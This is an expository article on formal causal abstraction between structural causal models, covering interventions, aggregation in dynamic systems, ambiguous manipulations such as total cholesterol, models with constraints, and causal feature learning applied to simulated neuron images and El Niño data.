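# Formal definitions of abstraction between structural causal models

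## Causal models, interventions and levels of description

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system mathematically, using a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that determines its value from the values of others. Unlike an ordinary statistical model, it also gives the result of an intervention, which holds a variable at some value regardless of its usual causes. One system can have several SCMs. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) give the example of a litre of gas, which contains around 10²² particles. A model could in principle follow the motion of every particle, but a model of temperature and pressure is more useful to anyone who only wants to reason about those two quantities. Similarly, Beckers and Halpern (2018) note in *Abstracting Causal Models* that a political scientist can describe an election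 by individual voters or by blocs of voters.

Causal abstraction is the theory of how a detailed, low-level structural causal model relates to a high-level model that replaces it with fewer or coarser variables. The theory sets out conditions under which conclusions about an intervention drawn from the high-level model are also correct for the underlying system.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) describes three settings in which researchers need such conditions. In climate science and neuroscience, the data and the hypotheses are often at different levels, and nobody knows the true low-level model. In neural network interpretability, researchers know the low-level model completely but still cannot interpret it. In causal representation learning, a program has to find suitable high-level variables from raw measurements.

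### The parts of a model

Beckers and Halpern's causal models contain exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. Every variable has a range of possible values, and every endogenous variable X has an equation F_X, a function that takes the values of all the other variables and returns a value for X. Most of those inputs usually make no difference, so X depends on Z only if, for some setting of the other inputs, changing Z changes the value F_X returns.

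A context is one setting u of all the exogenous variables. In an acyclic model, where no chain of dependence leads from a variable back to itself, a context determines a unique value for every endogenous variable. These values can be computed in order, starting with the variables that depend only on u, then the variables that depend on those, and so on. The resulting state is written M(u). Models with cycles may have no solution or several, so they need extra conditions.

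Rubenstein and colleagues give a small example, a room with two light bulbs and a window. The variables B1 and B2 are 1 if the corresponding bulb is shining and 0 if not, and Light is 1 if the room is light. The equations are

B1 = U1, B2 = U2, Light = OR(B1, B2, U3),

where OR returns 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and U3 can stand for daylight. In the context (U1, U2, U3) = (0, 1, 0) the solution is B1 = 0, B2 = 1, Light = 1.

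Authors define structural causal models differently. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, lists the assumptions that most proposals for abstraction share: finitely many endogenous variables with finite ranges, an acyclic graph, and exactly one exogenous variable for each endogenous one. Beckers and Halpern point out that the last assumption restricts models without probabilities, since a common outside cause can no longer make two endogenous variables vary together. Adding a probability distribution over contexts removes this restriction, because the exogenous variables can then be correlated. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, drop both the exogenous variables and the probabilities because they have neural networks in mind, where a given input fixes every later value. In their version, an input variable has a constant as its equation,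 and the user overwrites it to feed in a particular input.

### Hard interventions and their order

A hard intervention, written do(X = x) or X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. It may act on several variables at once. M(u, i) is the solution, in context u, of the model altered by intervention i. The null intervention ∅ changes nothing, so M(u, ∅) = M(u).

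Setting a variable is different from learning its value. Suppose U1, U2 and U3 in the light-bulb model are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The room is then dark only when all three are 0, which has probability 1/8. Someone who finds the room light should raise the probability that bulb 1 is shining from 1/2 to (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7. But if a visitor brings in a lamp, so that Light = 1 regardless of the bulbs and daylight, finding the room light is no evidence about bulb 1, and the probability stays at 1/2. Bringing in the lamp is the intervention do(Light = 1), which makes Light independent of its usual causes and leaves those causes unchanged.

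Many definitions of abstraction give each model a set of allowed interventions, and only these count when two models are compared. In the light-bulb example, Rubenstein and colleagues suppose that nobody can reach the switch and the window has no curtains, but the bulbs can be removed. The allowed interventions are then ∅, do(B1 = 0), do(B2 = 0) and do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0). Some interventions are impossible in practice and others are of no interest, so the modeller chooses which to allow, and this choice greatly affects the comparison.

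Interventions are ordered by extension. An intervention j extends an intervention i, written i ≤ j, if j sets every variable that i sets, to the same value, and possibly sets others. For example, do(B1 = 0) ≤ do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0), and ∅ ≤ i for every i. Geiger and colleagues write an intervention as the set of values it assigns, which makes the order set inclusion. Many pairs are incomparable. For instance, do(B1 = 0) and do(B2 = 0) set different variables, while do(B1 = 0) and do(B1 = 1) set the same variable to different values. Physically, i ≤ j means that one can carry out i and then reach j without undoing anything, as when one takes out the first bulb and later the second. Rubenstein and colleagues count their attention to this order among their paper's contributions, since a translation between two models ought to reflect the fact that some actions build on others.

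### Distributions, and how to translate them

With a probability distribution P over contexts, each intervention induces a distribution over complete states. The probability of a state v under the intervention i is the total probability of the contexts that lead to v once i is in place:

P({u : M(u, i) = v}).

D(i) denotes this induced distribution. An SCM gives one joint distribution for each allowed intervention, whereas a statistical model with fixed parameters gives only one. In the light-bulb model, the probability that the room is light is 7/8 under ∅, 3/4 under do(B1 = 0), and 1/2 when both bulbs are out and only daylight is left.

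A function f from states to a coarser description also maps distributions over states to distributions over that description. The pushforward of a distribution through f gives each value w the total probability of the states that f maps to w. Let f count the shining bulbs. Under ∅ the count is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4. The probability of 1 is the sum over the two states in which exactly one bulb shines. Under do(B1 = 0) the count is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. This intervention changes the distribution of the count but does not fix its value, which causes a problem when the count is treated as a causal variable in its own right.

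### Two models and a square

Let M_L be a low-level model and M_H a high-level one, with induced distributions D_L and D_H. Two maps connect the models. The map τ takes each complete low-level state to a complete high-level state, and the map ω takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level intervention. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) call τ the state map and ω the intervention map in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*.

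*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives a climate example in which the low-level model's variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of locations in the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model has one coarse variable for wind and one for temperature, and a value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. Here τ maps the measurements across the grid to a pair of labels, and ω maps many different changes in the wind pattern to the same change in the coarse wind variable.

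A low-level intervention i gives a distribution over high-level states in two ways. We can apply i to M_L and map the resulting distribution through τ, or we can map i to the high-level intervention ω(i) and apply that to M_H.

```
    i     ----- ω ----->     ω(i)
    |                         |
    v                         v
  D_L(i)  ----- τ ----->   D_H(ω(i))
```

The square commutes if both routes end in the same place:

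τ(D_L(i)) = D_H(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i,

where τ(D_L(i)) is the pushforward of D_L(i) through τ. This property is interventional consistency. In models without probabilities the same square has single states at the bottom, and the two routes must then agree on the state itself.

Some interventions have to be left out of an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues observe that when τ merges several variables into one, a low-level intervention on only some of them is a partial intervention on the merged variable, and no high-level intervention matches it. Taking out one bulb is an example, because the count remains random afterwards, whereas do(count = c) fixes it. They see a similar difficulty at the high level. The ideal gas law ties temperature, pressure and volume together, so it is unclear whether changing the temperature while keeping the other two constant is meaningful.

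### A sum and a difference

A model small enough to check by hand will serve as a test case for the definitions. It has two binary causes, X1 = U1 and X2 = U2, and one effect Y. The effect is Y = X1 + X2 in the sum version and Y = X1 − X2 in the difference version. The proposed high-level model keeps only the total S = X1 + X2 and the effect Y, so τ(x1, x2, y) = (x1 + x2, y).

| X1 | X2 | S | Y in the sum version | Y in the difference version |
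|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the two middle rows, the settings (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same total, S = 1. Y is 1 for both in the sum version, but in the difference version it is −1 for one and 1 for the other, so the total does not determine Y. Total cholesterol is a real example of this, since it adds together two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease.

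To check whether the square commutes, let U1 and U2 be independent fair coins, and allow the null intervention and the four joint settings of X1 and X2. Let ω send ∅ to ∅ and do(X1 = x1, X2 = x2) to do(S = x1 + x2). For the sum version, let the high-level model have Y = S, with S equal to 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Under ∅, both routes give the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) for (S, Y) with the same probabilities. Under do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1), both routes give (1, 1) with certainty. The routes also agree under the other two settings, so the square commutes.

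In the difference version, a high-level model can exactly reproduce the translated low-level distribution when there is no intervention (∅). In one such model, S has the same probabilities as before, Y is 0 when S is 0 or 2, and a separate fair coin chooses between −1 and 1 when S is 1. But under do(S = 1), this high-level model gives Y = 1 with probability 1/2, while the low-level model always gives 1 or always gives −1, depending on which cause was switched on. No other equation for Y can fix this, because do(S = 1) induces a single distribution, which cannot equal both low-level ones. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, make the general point that two low-level values with different downstream effects cannot share a high-level value.

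Whether a summary is good depends on the equation that uses it, not on the loss of detail as such. Suppose the high-level model kept the difference X1 − X2 instead of the total. Like the total, the difference has three values and merges two of the four settings, in this case (0, 0) and (1, 1). It is a good summary for the difference version, where both settings give Y = 0, but a bad one for the sum version, where they give 0 and 2.

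S works for the sum, but whether it fails for the difference depends on which contexts and interventions are allowed and on the choice of ω. If the context (0, 1) has probability zero and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) is not an allowed intervention, the conflict in the difference version never arises, and a high-level model with Y = 1 at S = 1 passes every check. Changing the map ω can also make S pass. Suppose ω sends do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) to do(S = 1, Y = 1) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) to do(S = 1, Y = −1), and is otherwise unchanged. With the coin-flipping model above, the equation then holds for all five interventions, but only because ω now sets the value of Y that the high-level model was supposed to predict.

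A definition based on the commuting square must therefore also specify which interventions and contexts count and how much freedom τ and ω have. Lorenz and Tull report that there is still no consensus on which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation. All of these notions are meant to define when a high-level model faithfully describes the same system as the low-level one.

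## Aggregate variables and ambiguous manipulations (1961–2004)

Researchers were replacing groups of variables with single variables decades before anyone defined an abstraction between causal models. Economists did this with dynamic systems, whose equations give the rate at which each variable changes. *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) showed that a single variable can represent each group when the system is nearly decomposable.

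### One variable per block

In a linear dynamic system, the rate of change of each variable is a weighted sum of the variables. The weights form a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of variable j on the rate of change of variable i. The system is completely decomposable if the variables can be ordered so that every nonzero entry lies in one of several square blocks along the diagonal. It then consists of subsystems that do not affect each other. In a nearly decomposable system, the entries outside the blocks are very small instead of zero. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, write such a matrix as P = P* + εC, where P* contains only the blocks, ε is a small number and C is any matrix of the same size.

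Simon illustrated this with heat flow in a building. The outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into offices. Suppose room A contains offices 1 and 2, room B contains offices 3 and 4, and only offices 2 and 3 touch the wall between the rooms. If heat passes through a partition fifty times as readily as through that wall, the matrix could be as follows, with x1 to x4 the office temperatures and time in minutes:

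```
          x1      x2   |   x3      x4
x1'       -1       1   |    0       0
x2'        1   -1.02   | 0.02       0
        ---------------+---------------
x3'        0    0.02   | -1.02      1
x4'        0       0   |    1      -1
```

The second row means x2' = (x1 − x2) + 0.02(x3 − x2), so office 2 gains heat from any warmer neighbour.

The eigenvalues of the matrix are the rates at which the system's separate patterns of change grow or die out. Here they are 0, −0.0198, −2 and −2.02. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the state in which all four offices have the same temperature, which never changes. The two eigenvalues near −2 correspond to temperature differences within a room, which halve about every 21 seconds. The eigenvalue −0.0198 corresponds to the temperature difference between the rooms, which takes 35 minutes to halve.

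Now let mA and mB be the mean temperatures of the two rooms. Averaging the first two rows gives mA' = 0.01(x3 − x2), which still refers to individual offices. But after a few minutes the offices in each room have nearly equalised, so x2 is close to mA and x3 is close to mB. Substituting the means gives a model with one variable per room:

mA' ≈ 0.01(mB − mA), mB' ≈ 0.01(mA − mB).

In this model the gap between the rooms shrinks at a rate of 0.02, compared with 0.0198 in the full one.

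Simon and Ando described the behaviour of such systems in four stages. First, each block moves towards its own internal equilibrium, almost independently of the others. Second, each block's slowest pattern dominates. Third, the variables in each block move together in fixed proportions as the whole system approaches equilibrium. Fourth, the slowest pattern of the whole system dominates.

The fixed proportions need not be equal. Iwasaki and Bhandari give an invented ecosystem in which the block for a predator and its prey has the rows (−50, 23) and (−1, −0.1). Its eigenvalues are about −0.565 and −49.5, and the slow pattern keeps predators and prey in the ratio 0.465 to 1. Once the fast pattern has died out, a total population y consists of about 0.318y predators and 0.682y prey. To build the aggregate model, Iwasaki and Bhandari add up the equations in each block and replace each original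 variable with its share of the block's total.

One variable per block is enough only if each block has a single slowest pattern and all these patterns die out more slowly than every pattern the aggregate model discards. A block with several slow patterns needs several aggregate variables. For stochastic systems, whose matrices contain transition probabilities, *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) derives how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks.

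This theory is about prediction, but the building example can also test an intervention. It shows that the mean temperature of room A is a poor causal variable for the first minute after the intervention but a good one afterwards. Suppose every office is at 20 degrees and someone heats either office 1 or office 2 to 30. Both actions raise the mean of room A to 25, and the aggregate model predicts that the mean will then start to fall by 0.05 degrees a minute. In the full model, it starts to fall by 0.1 degrees a minute if office 2 was heated, but does not fall at first if office 1 was heated. After five minutes, the choice of office hardly matters, because every office is within 0.05 degrees of the temperature it would have had under the other action.

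### Causal order and time-scale

Simplifying a dynamic model can also change which variables cause which. *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure* (Iwasaki, 1988) studies this using causal ordering, Simon's method from the 1950s for finding the direction of causation in a set of equations. The method requires a self-contained system, which has as many equations as unknowns and no part that is over-determined or redundant. One finds the smallest sets of equations that can be solved on their own, solves them, substitutes the results into the rest, and repeats. Within an equation, the variables solved last depend causally on those solved earlier. The method uses only which variables appear in which equations, not the equations' exact form, but each equation has to describe a real mechanism.

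Iwasaki's example is a bathtub with an inflow Q_in, an outflow Q_out, an amount of water A, a pressure P at the bottom and a valve opening K. In equilibrium the equations are

Q_in = c2, K = c3, Q_out = Q_in, Q_out = K·P, A = c1·P,

where c1, c2 and c3 are constants. The first two can be solved on their own. They fix Q_out through the third equation, then P through the fourth, and finally A through the fifth. The causal order is therefore Q_in → Q_out → P → A, with K also a cause of P. This looks backwards, since most people would say that more water means more pressure, which means more outflow.

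The order is still right for equilibrium values. If someone opens the valve further, the outflow rises at first, which lowers the water level and the pressure until the outflow equals the inflow again. Only P and A end up different, so the equilibrium outflow does not depend on the valve.

Iwasaki recovers the intuitive order by replacing Q_out = Q_in with the differential equation A' = Q_in − Q_out. Over a very short time A hardly changes, so one can treat it as a constant when ordering the other variables. The order is then A → P → Q_out, and K is also a cause of Q_out. Over a longer time the two flows change A, which closes a feedback loop.

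Iwasaki calls this a mixed model because some of its equations hold instantly and others take time. Two operations derive it from a fully dynamic model, in which pressure and outflow also take time to adjust. Equilibrating an equation sets its rate of change to zero, assuming the variable adjusts almost at once. Exogenizing an equation removes the influence of the other variables, assuming the variable barely responds to them. If the variable also barely changes, it becomes a constant. Together with aggregating blocks, these operations turn a detailed dynamic model into a simpler one for a chosen time-scale.

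Exogenizing an equation always leaves a self-contained system. Equilibrating is also safe when the equation is self-regulating, meaning that the variable appears in the formula for its own rate of change. The bathtub's equation for A is not self-regulating. Equilibrating it while pressure and outflow still adjust slowly would leave the short-term model with three equations for the two flows and none for the amount of water. The same step works and gives the equilibrium model above once pressure and outflow are in equilibrium, so the order of simplification matters.

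The equilibrium and mixed models both describe the tub correctly, but the valve affects the outflow in only one of them. Weinberger's *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* concludes more generally, from the dynamic causal models that Iwasaki and Simon published in 1994, that even which variables are exogenous can vary with the time-scale. Mooij's *Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) gives a complete causal analysis of the bathtub. Later definitions of abstraction that allow cycles address whether an equilibrium model is an abstraction of a dynamic one.

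### Total cholesterol

In the building, heat flows fast enough to soon remove the difference between two ways of warming a room, but no such process makes two kinds of cholesterol interchangeable. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines asked what researchers can still infer in cases like the cholesterol one.

Spirtes and Scheines imagine an observational study from which researchers conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers do not know that LDL cholesterol causes the disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Different diets lower the two in different proportions, so trials of these diets give conflicting results. Each trial may be sound, but lowering total cholesterol can mean different interventions on LDL and HDL. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the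 variable's value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. Such manipulations violate the usual assumption in theories of causation that the effect of setting a variable does not depend on how it is set.

In their formal example, HDL and LDL are each low or high, independently of each other, with probability 0.2 of high HDL and 0.4 of high LDL. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. This is a definition and not a causal mechanism, so the graph marks it with a special kind of arrow. HDL also affects a Disease 1, and LDL a Disease 2. The probability of heart disease depends on both:

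| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

The probability of heart disease is 0.484 in the whole population and about 0.61 among people with medium total cholesterol. A drug that brings someone's total to medium could give a probability of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol it raises. The figure of 0.61 would be right only for a mixture of treatments that produced the two combinations that give a medium total in the same proportions as in the population.

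An analyst asked for the effect of setting the total to medium could report both values, put a prior probability on the underlying combinations, or answer "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines consider a single number without a warning misleading, and point out that a randomised trial produces such a number. The trial's data would not show that another way of reaching the same total has a different effect.

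They then ask what researchers could learn from a large sample if they measured only total cholesterol, heart disease and the two other diseases, and could not rule out unmeasured common causes. The inference relies on two principles. The causal Markov principle is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its effects. The faithfulness principle is that every conditional independence in the data follows from the causal graph rather than from a numerical coincidence.

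Researchers who assume that every manipulation is unambiguous would wrongly conclude that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. If total cholesterol caused Disease 1, its correlation with Disease 2 would make the two diseases correlated. In fact, setting total cholesterol to high requires high HDL, which raises the probability of Disease 1 from 0.34 to 0.9. If the researchers allow for ambiguity, they get the answer "can't tell", which is less informative but correct.

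Spirtes and Scheines compare this with a second system in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high. Both ways of reaching a medium total now give a probability of 0.3. They call such an effect determinate. The effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1 is still not determinate. The table gives all the conclusions, where TC is total cholesterol and HD is heart disease.

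| Effect of | On | Parts matter, ambiguity ruled out | Parts matter, ambiguity allowed | Only total matters, ambiguity ruled out | Only total matters, ambiguity allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either disease | The other disease | None | None | None | None |
| Either disease | TC or HD | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| TC | Either disease | None | Can't tell | None | Can't tell |
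| TC | HD | Can't tell | Can't tell | P(HD given TC) | P(HD given TC) |
| HD | Either disease | None | Can't tell | None | None |
| HD | TC | Can't tell | Can't tell | None | None |

The most useful result is that when only total cholesterol matters for heart disease, researchers can find its effect from observational data without measuring HDL or LDL, even if they allow that manipulating total cholesterol may be ambiguous. The evidence is that heart disease is independent of Disease 1 and Disease 2 given total cholesterol. But this inference requires a weaker faithfulness principle. In a graph where HDL and LDL each cause heart disease, the two combinations that produce medium total cholesterol have equal effects only by numerical coincidence. Ordinary faithfulness rules out such coincidences, so Spirtes and Scheines make an exception for them.

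For both systems, the existing search algorithms remain reliable if one interprets their output more cautiously, but this does not hold in general. If Disease 1 and Disease 2 are correlated, and become independent only given some other measured variable, no simple reinterpretation of the output is both reliable and informative. In the cases of this kind that Spirtes and Scheines had examined, an algorithm could detect the problem from the data and answer "can't tell". They did not know in general when this is possible, and left open whether a practical algorithm exists for all cases.

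Whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on the outcome and the level of detail. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that many arrangements of atoms can realise the same LDL and HDL levels. Manipulating those levels is still unambiguous in the example, because all of these arrangements have the same effect on heart disease. Manipulating total cholesterol is ambiguous when LDL and HDL affect heart disease differently, and the mapping to total cholesterol is then not an exact transformation under the 2017 definition.

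### Keeping the sum and its parts

One response to the ambiguity is to remove total cholesterol from the model and keep only its parts, but doctors measure the total and often estimate LDL from it. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) therefore extends causal models so that a total and its parts can appear together.

An ordinary SCM cannot properly represent aggregate variables such as total cholesterol, because it treats the sum that defines the total as a mechanism that an intervention can override. Suppose a patient has HDL 50, LDL 120 and VLDL (a third kind of cholesterol) 30, and the model includes the equation TOT = HDL + LDL + VLDL. Under do(TOT = 220), the model sets the total to 220, but the parts still add up to 200 and the arteries are unaffected.

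A causal model with constraints has a set C in addition to its variables and equations. C contains the permitted combinations of a context and a complete state, here those in which the total equals the sum. Some endogenous variables may have no equation, and the constraint alone can then determine them, as it does for TOT. After an intervention, a state counts as a solution only if it satisfies the remaining equations and is permitted by C in the given context. A claim about the intervention's effect is true if it holds in every solution.

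With only this change, do(TOT = 220) has no solution, because diet still fixes the three parts and their sum is still 200. Every claim about its effects is then vacuously true. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation, disc(X), which disconnects X from its equation and leaves its value to the constraints. An intervention on the total can now state which parts are free to change:

- With disc(LDL), LDL rises to 140 and the other parts stay the same, which is bad for the arteries.
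- With disc(HDL), HDL rises to 70, which is good for them.
- With disc(VLDL), VLDL rises to 50, and the level of triglycerides, which are harmful, rises with it.
- With all three disconnected, every split that adds up to 220 is a solution. This is the ambiguous manipulation of Spirtes and Scheines.

In the sum-and-difference test case, let X1 = X2 = 0, and let S have no equation, only the constraint S = X1 + X2. Setting S to 1 with both causes disconnected gives two solutions for (X1, X2), namely (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the sum version, Y is 1 in both solutions, so the model supports the claim that the intervention makes Y = 1. In the difference version, Y is 1 in one solution and −1 in the other, so the model supports neither value. An effect is therefore determinate when all the solutions agree on it, a definition that doesn't require probabilities.

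Disconnection can also distinguish ways of changing a variable that has no parts. A point at (3, 4) in the plane has horizontal position X = 3, vertical position Y = 4 and distance R = 5 from the origin. Moving it to X = 4 could mean sliding it horizontally to (4, 4), sliding it outwards along its ray to (4, 5⅓), or rotating it about the origin to (4, 3). Each corresponds to disconnecting a different two of the three variables Y, R and angle. Rotation cannot set X to 6, since the point is only 5 from the origin.

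Beckers and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for models with finitely many variables and values. One of these axioms is that a claim holds after disconnecting X exactly when it holds for every value one could set X to, so disc(X) is convenient but adds no expressive power.

Beckers and colleagues also connect their models to abstraction. Given a map τ from a low-level model to a high-level one, one can combine the variables and equations of both in a single model and let C contain only the states in which the high-level values are the τ-image of the low-level ones. This records τ without showing that it is a good summary. Suppose the low-level model is the difference version and the high-level equation gives Y = 1 whenever S = 1. In the context (0, 1) the low-level value is −1, so the combined model has no solution even without an intervention. Beckers and colleagues propose to represent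 disallowed interventions by a lack of solutions too, so a missing solution can mean either that an intervention is disallowed or that the summary is faulty. They acknowledge that a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful is still needed.

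## Macrovariables as groups of micro-level states (2015–2017)

Spirtes and Scheines took an existing aggregate, total cholesterol, and studied what goes wrong when people manipulate it. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona asked how to construct an aggregate that avoids this problem. Their method, causal feature learning, treats all the low-level measurements of the cause as a single variable with a huge number of states, such as every possible image on a screen. It then groups these states, rather than sorting variables into groups and combining each group. A macrovariable records which group the current state belongs to.

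### Two ways to group states

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define two groupings of the states of a low-level cause X with respect to an effect Y. The observational partition puts x and x' in the same class if seeing either one leads to the same prediction about Y:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y | X = x') for every y.

The causal partition puts them in the same class if setting X to either one has the same effect on Y:

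P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = P(Y = y | do(X = x')) for every y.

The macrovariable cause C has one value for each causal class. Setting C to a value means setting X to any state in the corresponding class. By definition, all states in a class have the same effect on Y, so manipulating C is never ambiguous with respect to Y.

In the sum-and-difference test case, X is the pair (X1, X2). In the sum version, the causal classes are {(0, 0)}, {(0, 1), (1, 0)} and {(1, 1)}, which correspond to the values of the total S. In the difference version, they are {(0, 0), (1, 1)}, {(0, 1)} and {(1, 0)}, which correspond to the values of X1 − X2. The definition therefore selects the summary that works in each version. In the first cholesterol example, all four combinations of HDL and LDL carry different risks of heart disease, so each forms its own class and no coarser cause exists.

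*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) also groups the states of the effect. Two effect states y and y' belong to the same class if P(y | do(x)) = P(y' | do(x)) for every x. The members of a class are therefore always equally likely, so one can recover the probability of each from the probability of the class. Requiring equal probabilities makes the rule strict. If Y includes an irrelevant coin toss, the rule groups states that differ only in the toss when the coin is fair, but separates them when it is biased because their probabilities then differ.

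### How a confounder splits causal classes

A confounder is a common cause of X and Y. If H is a hidden confounder, the two kinds of probability are

P(y | x) = Σ_h P(y | x, h) P(h | x),

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_h P(y | x, h) P(h).

They differ only in the weights on h, because seeing x is evidence about H and setting x is not. Two states with the same effect can therefore lead to different predictions if they are evidence for different values of H.

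The running example in this work is a neuron that responds to images. In the version in Chalupka (2017), *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, H is a fair coin that could stand for whether a tree is nearby. When H = 1, the image contains a vertical bar, and the neuron is also more likely to fire for reasons unrelated to the image. A second fair coin decides whether the image contains a horizontal bar, which does make the neuron more likely to fire. The table gives the neuron's firing probability for each of the four image types, with the thesis's decimals written as fractions.

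| Image | If H = 0 | If H = 1 | Image seen | Image set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical only | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |

An image without a vertical bar occurs naturally only when H = 0, so its "seen" value comes from the first column, while the "seen" value of an image with one comes from the second. The "set" value is the average of both columns, because drawing a bar on a screen does not change H. The observational partition has four classes, and the causal partition has two, which depend only on the horizontal bar. Chalupka calls the vertical bar a spurious correlate because it helps to predict firing without causing it.

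### The causal coarsening theorem

In this example every causal class is a union of observational classes. The causal coarsening theorem states that this is nearly always so. As Chalupka's thesis sets it out, the assumptions are that:

- X, Y and H are discrete.
- X causes Y, H may cause both, and H includes all the confounding between them.
- Y does not influence X.

The theorem also uses a third grouping, the confounding partition, which puts x and x' together if P(x | h) = P(x' | h) for every h. It concerns the set of all joint distributions of X, Y and H that have a given causal partition and a given confounding partition. For any choice of these two partitions, the distributions whose causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational partition have measure zero within this set, so randomly chosen probabilities would almost never produce one.

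The theorem fails only if two states with different effects lead to the same prediction. For that to happen, the probabilities must satisfy a nontrivial polynomial equation, whose solutions have measure zero.

Changing the table slightly gives an exception. Suppose that, depending on H, the neuron fires with probability 0 or 1/2 when there is no horizontal bar, and 1/2 or 1 when there is one. The "seen" column becomes 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and the "set" column becomes 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The vertical-only and horizontal-only images now share an observational class, although the horizontal-only image makes the neuron fire three times as often.

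The 2014 version of the theorem fixed the observational partition instead, and a reviewer later found an error in it. Most of the probability assignments consistent with a fixed, coarse observational partition are coincidences like this one. Many choices of probabilities give the two kinds of image the same prediction, and in almost all of them the two kinds have different effects.

The appeal to measure zero is awkward because two states having exactly the same effect is itself a coincidence of measure zero, as Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*. To answer this, Chalupka assumes from the start that nature contains macrovariables. That assumption gives equal effects a common explanation, but it doesn't explain why a confounder would exactly cancel a difference in effects. Spirtes and Scheines needed a similar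 exception to faithfulness. If the assumption is false, every state may be its own class. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) also note this possibility in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, which extends the theorem to continuous variables by dividing their values into bins.

### One experiment per class

The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed to find the causal partition. The 2014 procedure has four steps:

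1. Use observational data to sort the images into observational classes.
2. Choose one image from each class and measure its effect by experiment.
3. Give every image in the class the same causal label, so that classes with equal effects merge.
4. Train a neural network on these labels to predict the causal class of new images.

For the neuron, this takes four experimental conditions, however many images there are. The experiments are needed to tell which of the four classes to merge, so *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) overstates the theorem by saying it shows that the causal partition can be learned from observational instead of experimental data.

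Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt tested the method on simulated images of this kind, each with at most one bar in each direction and random noise in about 3% of the pixels. They also trained a manipulator, a program that searches for the smallest edit that would change an image's causal class. After each round they checked the altered images against the true model, added the results to the training data and retrained the network.

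In the first round, almost 40% of the manipulations failed to change the neuron's behaviour as intended. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the manipulator had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar and leave the vertical one alone. The initial failure rate was high even though the network had already learned from causal labels obtained through the theorem, because correct labels for naturally occurring images were not enough for it to predict the effects of the manipulator's artificial images.

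### El Niño as a macrovariable

In the 2016 study, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues applied the method to real data to see whether it could find El Niño and La Niña from wind and temperature maps alone. El Niño is a warming of the equatorial Pacific that climate scientists link to weakened easterly winds, and La Niña is the opposite phase. The standard definition uses the temperature anomaly, or departure from normal, in one region of the ocean.

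They used 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014. Each pair showed the east–west wind and the sea surface temperature across the equatorial Pacific, averaged over a week. A neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and the algorithm grouped wind maps with similar predictions. It then grouped temperature maps according to how common similar maps were under each class of wind. The researchers asked for four classes of each and named them afterwards. These are the resulting probabilities of each temperature class given the wind class:

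| Wind | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

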